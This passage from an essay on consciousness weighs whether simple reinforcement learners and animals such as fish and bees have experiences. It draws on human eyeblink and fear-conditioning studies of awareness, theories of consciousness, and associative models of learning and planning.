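Even if consciousness increased gradually in animals, the simplest learners might have none, just as a person can go bald gradually without having been slightly bald as a teenager. The first premise shows at most that there is no sharp line, so Tomasik must also claim that reinforcement learners are past the point where sentience begins. Some philosophers also deny that there can be borderline cases of consciousness, and Schwitzgebel treats that question as open.

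The second premise has become less secure since 2014. Tomasik relied partly on evidence that the dopamine system implements a form of TD learning, and ANCCR now explains some dopamine recordings better. Even if ANCCR is right, TD programs would still loosely resemble animals, because both learn to predict good and bad outcomes. How much that resemblance matters depends on the third premise, and the thirty-weight program is a hard case for it. The program receives a number called "reward", but multiplying every reward by −1 would only reverse the signs of its weights, and the program has no behaviour that could distinguish pleasure from pain.

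Tomasik also argues that people who think consciousness is all or nothing should still give some probability to reinforcement learners having experiences that matter. Even a small probability could become important if there were enough programs. If one program deserved a billionth of the concern due to a rat, a billion copies would deserve as much concern as one rat. But nobody knows how to choose between a billionth, a trillionth and zero, so the argument gives people a reason to keep studying the question but little guidance on how to treat the programs.

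## Simple learning models and the evidence from human and animal conditioning

A program with thirty weights can produce both trace and second-order conditioning, and it has no global workspace. These forms of conditioning are part of the case for thinking that fish and honeybees are conscious. But if a program this small can produce the behaviour, the behaviour alone gives no reason to think that the animals have anything more than the program has.

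This argument weakens the evidence but doesn't show that any animal is unconscious. In the earlier example, finding an ability that was nine times as common in conscious animals raised the probability of consciousness from 50% to 90%. If the observer decides, because of the program, that the ability is only twice as common in conscious animals, the probability rises only to 67%.

A program that learns across a gap in time between a stimulus and its outcome shows one way to produce the behaviour, but a fish may produce it differently. Similarly, a person who closes a window to keep a room warm may well feel cold, even though a thermostat can keep the room warm without feeling anything. To judge whether this kind of learning is a sign of consciousness in animals, we need to know how often animals have evolved to do it without consciousness, and a program is poor evidence of that. We also need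 some reason to think that brains bridge the gap in a way that involves consciousness. The best place to look for one is in studies of people, who can report what they noticed.

### Awareness and the learned blink

In 1998 Robert Clark and Larry Squire published an experiment in which one sound came before a puff of air to the eye and another sound did not. People counted as having learned if they blinked more often at the first sound than at the second. They watched a film during the trials and afterwards answered questions about what they had noticed. When there was a gap of half a second to a second between the sound and the puff, only the people who had noticed the relation learned to blink. When the sound and puff overlapped, people learned to blink whether or not they had noticed the relation.

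Patients with amnesia from damage to the hippocampus learned normally when there was no gap between the stimuli but failed to learn when there was one. *A neural model of normal and abnormal learning and memory consolidation* quotes Clark and Squire's conclusion that trace conditioning "requires the acquisition and retention of conscious knowledge", and notes that they said little about the mechanism. The groups were also small. Northwestern University slides that reproduce the graphs list three to seven people for each curve, over 120 trials.

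A year later Clark and Squire tried to change what people noticed. A second task that kept people from noticing the relation disrupted trace conditioning but not delay conditioning, and explaining the relation beforehand helped with trace conditioning. But people who heard the explanation and then did a distracting task also learned poorly, so knowing the relation was not enough. They may also have needed to pay attention to the sounds.

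Manns, Clark and Squire (2000), in *Parallel Acquisition of Awareness and Trace Eyeblink Classical Conditioning*, tracked awareness trial by trial. They asked some people to predict the air puff and others to predict their own blinks. Only those predicting the puff learned to blink to the signal, and their knowledge of the relation between signal and puff grew at about the same time as their blinking. That timing is consistent with noticing the relation causing the learning, but also with attention causing both.

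### Does awareness matter without a gap?

Other laboratories have mostly found that awareness matters just as much in delay conditioning. Knuttinen (2001) found this, and so did *Awareness is necessary for differential trace and delay eyeblink conditioning in humans* (2011), which used Clark and Squire's procedure. In *Parallel acquisition of awareness and differential delay eyeblink conditioning*, a second task made people become aware more slowly, and only those who could predict the puff learned.

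Squire's group answered that telling two sounds apart might sometimes need conscious memory, and that a single sound would be a purer test. Lovibond and colleagues ran that test with 166 students (*The role of contingency awareness in single-cue human eyeblink conditioning*, 2013). They told the students the experiment was about judging loudness. On 50 trials a tone came before the puff, on 25 the puff came alone, and on 25 nothing happened. The tone and puff were separated by a one-second gap for 84 students and overlapped for the other 82.

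A questionnaire classed 114 students as aware and 52 as unaware. The aware students learned more, and this difference did not depend on the gap. The unaware students showed a slight sign of learning (p = 0.055), which disappeared under a stricter definition of "unaware". Among 79 students whose button presses showed when they became aware, blinking at the tone increased after that point.

Researchers still disagree about whether people need awareness to learn a delay task. *Awareness and differential eyeblink conditioning* (2020) reports that they can learn one without awareness when the two tones are easy to tell apart, and that awareness does not guarantee learning. *Learning and Timing of Voluntary Blink Responses Match Eyeblink Conditioning* explains that people who know a puff is coming may blink on purpose, which could make awareness look more important than it is. But deliberate blinking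 may not explain everything. In *Fast implicit and slow explicit learning of temporal context* (2025), people's learned blinks were almost always more precisely timed than their own button presses, and for most people the timing of the two was unrelated.

If Lovibond and colleagues are right, trace conditioning has no special link to awareness. If people need awareness even for delay conditioning with one tone, then either the limited learning that Ginsburg and Jablonka discount is also evidence of consciousness, or human learning is a poor guide to what simpler animals need to learn.

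### A compound, a gap and a loud noise

*Contingency awareness shapes neural responses in fear conditioning* (Pavlov, Menger and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the combination of abilities that UAL requires. Participants heard the name of an animal or a piece of clothing, then felt a vibration on one hand. At first, animals always went with one hand and clothing with the other, and a neutral sound followed. In half of the 220 test trials, the pairing was reversed and a loud noise followed.

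Neither the word nor the hand that felt the vibration predicted the noise by itself, so this was the biconditional problem, which a program that adds up weights cannot solve. The vibration also ended 0.8 seconds before the noise, which made it a trace task. Interviews afterwards showed that 50 people had worked out the rule and 31 had not.

Pavlov and colleagues looked for signs of learning in electrical activity recorded from the scalp. A slow signal that builds up before an expected event was larger before the noise than before the neutral sound in the aware group (p < 0.001). This difference was not clear in the unaware group (p = 0.105), but the planned comparison between the groups just missed significance (p = 0.072). The groups differed more clearly on an unplanned measure of the response to the vibration (p = 0.001).

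Pavlov and colleagues conclude that associative learning in people requires awareness of the relation between the stimuli, and they cite a meta-analysis of thirty studies that found no compelling evidence of fear conditioning without such awareness. But in their own results, the people who later became aware already showed signs of closer attention before the first loud noise, so attention may have led to both the awareness and the learning.

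### Learning asleep and learning about unseen stimuli

Arzi, Shedlesky and colleagues (2012), in *Humans can learn new information during sleep*, found trace conditioning in people who were asleep. People sniff harder at pleasant smells than at unpleasant ones, even in their sleep. The researchers played sleepers tones that came before pleasant or unpleasant smells, and on some trials left out the smell to measure the response to the tone alone. The sleepers began to sniff at the tones, and still did after waking. According to the Weizmann Institute's *A Lesson in Sleep Learning* (2012), the most rigorous attempts to teach sleepers verbal material had failed.

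This counts against the claim that trace conditioning requires conscious knowledge. It counts less against Birch and colleagues' view, since sleepers can dream and a sleeping brain still has the structures that make waking experience possible. The experiment suggests that such a brain can learn across a gap between stimuli without awareness of how they are related, but it can't show that an animal without those structures could do the same.

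The blinking experiments also tested whether people notice how stimuli are related, while the question about an animal such as a fish is whether it experiences the stimuli at all. A person who fails to notice that a tone predicts a puff has still heard the tone and felt the puff. Experiments that keep people from consciously seeing the stimuli address the question about animals more directly, and Birch and colleagues cite two. Skora and colleagues (2021) concluded that people need conscious awareness to learn which actions bring rewards, and Travers and colleagues (2018) concluded that people need it to learn quickly which visual cues matter. Birch and colleagues call the human evidence as a whole inconclusive but mostly supportive, and they know of no evidence that anyone can perform the full set of abilities in UAL unconsciously.

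### Gottlieb's objection

Even a perfect link between trace conditioning and awareness in people might not show much about consciousness in animals. Gottlieb argues that trace conditioning counts as evidence of consciousness on only a few theories. Trace conditioning requires attention, since distraction prevents it. It also requires the learner to hold the stimulus in working memory, which on his account is the same as having it in the global workspace. Trace conditioning is therefore evidence of consciousness only if access to the workspace is evidence of consciousness.

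Gottlieb asks for more than a correlation between the two. He borrows an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein, in which a man called Carmichael regularly takes his wife's birth control pills. It is extremely likely that Carmichael isn't pregnant, but the pills are not evidence of this, because they have nothing to do with the reason. By this standard, access is evidence of consciousness only if one probably helps to explain the other. Gottlieb then goes through the theories:

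| Theory | What makes a perception conscious | Does access help to explain consciousness, or the reverse? |
|---|---|---|
| Global workspace | Entry into the workspace | Yes |
| Jesse Prinz's attention theory | Attention that makes it available to working memory | Yes, but this is a close relative of workspace theory |
| Recurrent processing | Feedback between sensory areas | No |
| Most higher-order theories | Awareness of one's own mental state | No |
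| Hakwan Lau's reality monitoring | A mechanism that marks it out for the rest of the mind | Plausibly |
| Integrated information | A high degree of integration | Doubtful |
| Midbrain theory | Processing in the midbrain or its equivalent | No |

Different theories can lead to different conclusions about whether fruit flies have experiences. Gottlieb cites evidence that the flies can learn across gaps of up to 20 seconds. A workspace theorist might take this as a sign of experience. A theory that requires thoughts about one's own mental states would also require the flies to have a concept of themselves, and there is no evidence that insects have one.

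Gottlieb's standard of evidence may be too strict. A falling barometer is evidence of a coming storm because low pressure causes both, even though neither explains the other. Similarly, the brain structures that produce consciousness might also make trace conditioning possible. Gottlieb considers this argument and doubts that it works, partly because several theories don't say which structures those are. But a common cause can support an inference before anyone has identified the cause.

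Birch's best reply is that unlimited associative learning involves more than workspace access. The architecture that he, Ginsburg and Jablonka describe also has two-way connections within and between its parts. According to recurrent processing theory, feedback in perception is enough for consciousness, so an animal with this architecture would be conscious whether or not access explains anything. Birch and colleagues add that midbrain theory requires even less for consciousness than their list of hallmarks, and that integrated information theorists should accept that any evolved system with all the hallmarks is conscious.

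They also reject the remaining theories, the higher-order ones. Suppose someone sees a blue sky but thinks she is seeing a red one. If her experience is of blue, the thought seems to add nothing. If it is of red, her experience can be only as detailed as her thoughts, yet people can see far more shades than they have concepts for.

This reply restores most of the theories, but it requires the observer to infer a whole architecture from the fact that an animal learns across a gap. The thirty-weight program puts that inference in doubt. This problem may not matter much in practice. Gottlieb accepts that credible evidence on two theories might be enough to justify precautions in how people treat insects.

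### What brains do during the gap

Some evidence suggests that animals don't learn as the thirty-weight program does. Knuttinen cites experiments in which rabbits needed the hippocampus to learn across a 500-millisecond gap, and rats needed it for a 250-millisecond gap. But Ludvig and colleagues simulated hippocampal damage by making a memory trace fade faster. The need for a hippocampus therefore shows where some of the memory is, but doesn't show that the memory is conscious.

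The effects of distraction are more informative. An unrelated task would not affect the thirty-weight program's time features, but distraction disrupted trace conditioning in Clark and Squire's participants, and Gottlieb cites work suggesting that it does so in insects. This counts against the thirty-weight program as a model of people or insects, but not against every simple program, because one with a memory small enough for a distractor to overwrite would fail in the same way. So the reply about evolved brains can rule out particular mechanisms, but it has not yet shown that the remaining ones involve consciousness.

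### An associative model of planning

Programs can also match behaviour that looks much more intelligent than conditioning. Magnus Enquist, Stefano Ghirlanda and Johan Lind have spent several years testing how much of animal cognition a small associative model can reproduce. Ghirlanda, Lind and Enquist (2020), in *A-learning*, give its two learning rules. An animal meets a stimulus s, responds with a behaviour b and then meets the next stimulus s′:

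**Δw(s) = α[u(s′) + w(s′) − w(s)]**

**Δv(s → b) = α[u(s′) + w(s′) − v(s → b)]**

Here u is the inborn value of a stimulus, such as the taste of food, w is its learned value, and v is the value of making a particular response. Each rule has its own learning rate α. Both errors are TD errors without a discount. The model usually chooses the response with the highest v but sometimes tries others. With one typical setting, it chooses a response worth 1 over a response worth 0 about 95% of the time.

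Suppose a click regularly comes before food, so that w(click) is close to 1. A rat in the model will then learn to press a lever that produces only the click. The model can learn long sequences of actions by repeating this step. Lind used the model in 2018 to simulate experiments in which apes and ravens kept a tool that would get them food later. The simulated animal keeps the tool because the tool has gained value from earlier use, not because the animal pictures the future. Lind and colleagues applied the model to social learning in 2019.

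Ghirlanda and colleagues also report that the model reproduces several effects of changing a reward's value, although it stores no links between stimuli. Like a simple TD learner, it should still fail the strict devaluation test, because it can adjust to the new value only through stimuli present both in the home cage and at the test, or through new learning during the test.

These simulations are a problem for anyone who treats planning as a separate sign of consciousness, because a model can pass some planning tests by chaining learned values. They are less of a problem for Ginsburg and Jablonka, who chose associative learning as their marker of consciousness. As in the conditioning simulations, the modeller also supplies the stimuli ready-made, whereas an ape or a raven has to pick them out for itself.

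### "Merely associative" no longer means simple

Larger networks can also do this with the same kind of learning. Daniel Rothschild argues in *The New Associationism* that most of the successes of modern AI come from one basic process, the gradual correction of errors. Engineers have turned very different problems into predictions that a network can correct. A language model predicts missing words, an image generator predicts the noise added to a picture, and a chess program can use TD learning to predict how promising a position is.

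Rothschild concludes that an old objection to associationism, that associative learning is too weak to explain human thought, has nearly collapsed. Rothschild quotes Peter Carruthers, later a critic of the UAL theory, who wrote in 2002 that there were "principled reasons" why neural networks could not explain structured thinking or learning from a single example. Since then, networks trained by error correction have beaten people at chess and Go and solved Mathematical Olympiad problems.

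He doesn't claim that association explains everything. The networks depend on designs that no associationist of the twentieth century imagined, such as the attention mechanism in language models. Error correction trains the network, but what the trained network does can look more like reasoning than conditioning. The networks also learn from far more data than any person encounters, so their success doesn't show that people learn in the same way.

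If Rothschild's argument is right, we learn little about how much goes on inside an animal by calling its learning associative, because error correction can train a program with thirty weights or a network with billions. The argument from small programs depends on the learner being so small that hardly anyone would think it conscious, not on its learning rule, so it is no longer convincing if only a huge network can match the animal. For a fish or a bee, the useful comparison is with the smallest program that can learn the same things from the same sights and smells, in as few trials, and that fails under the same distractions.
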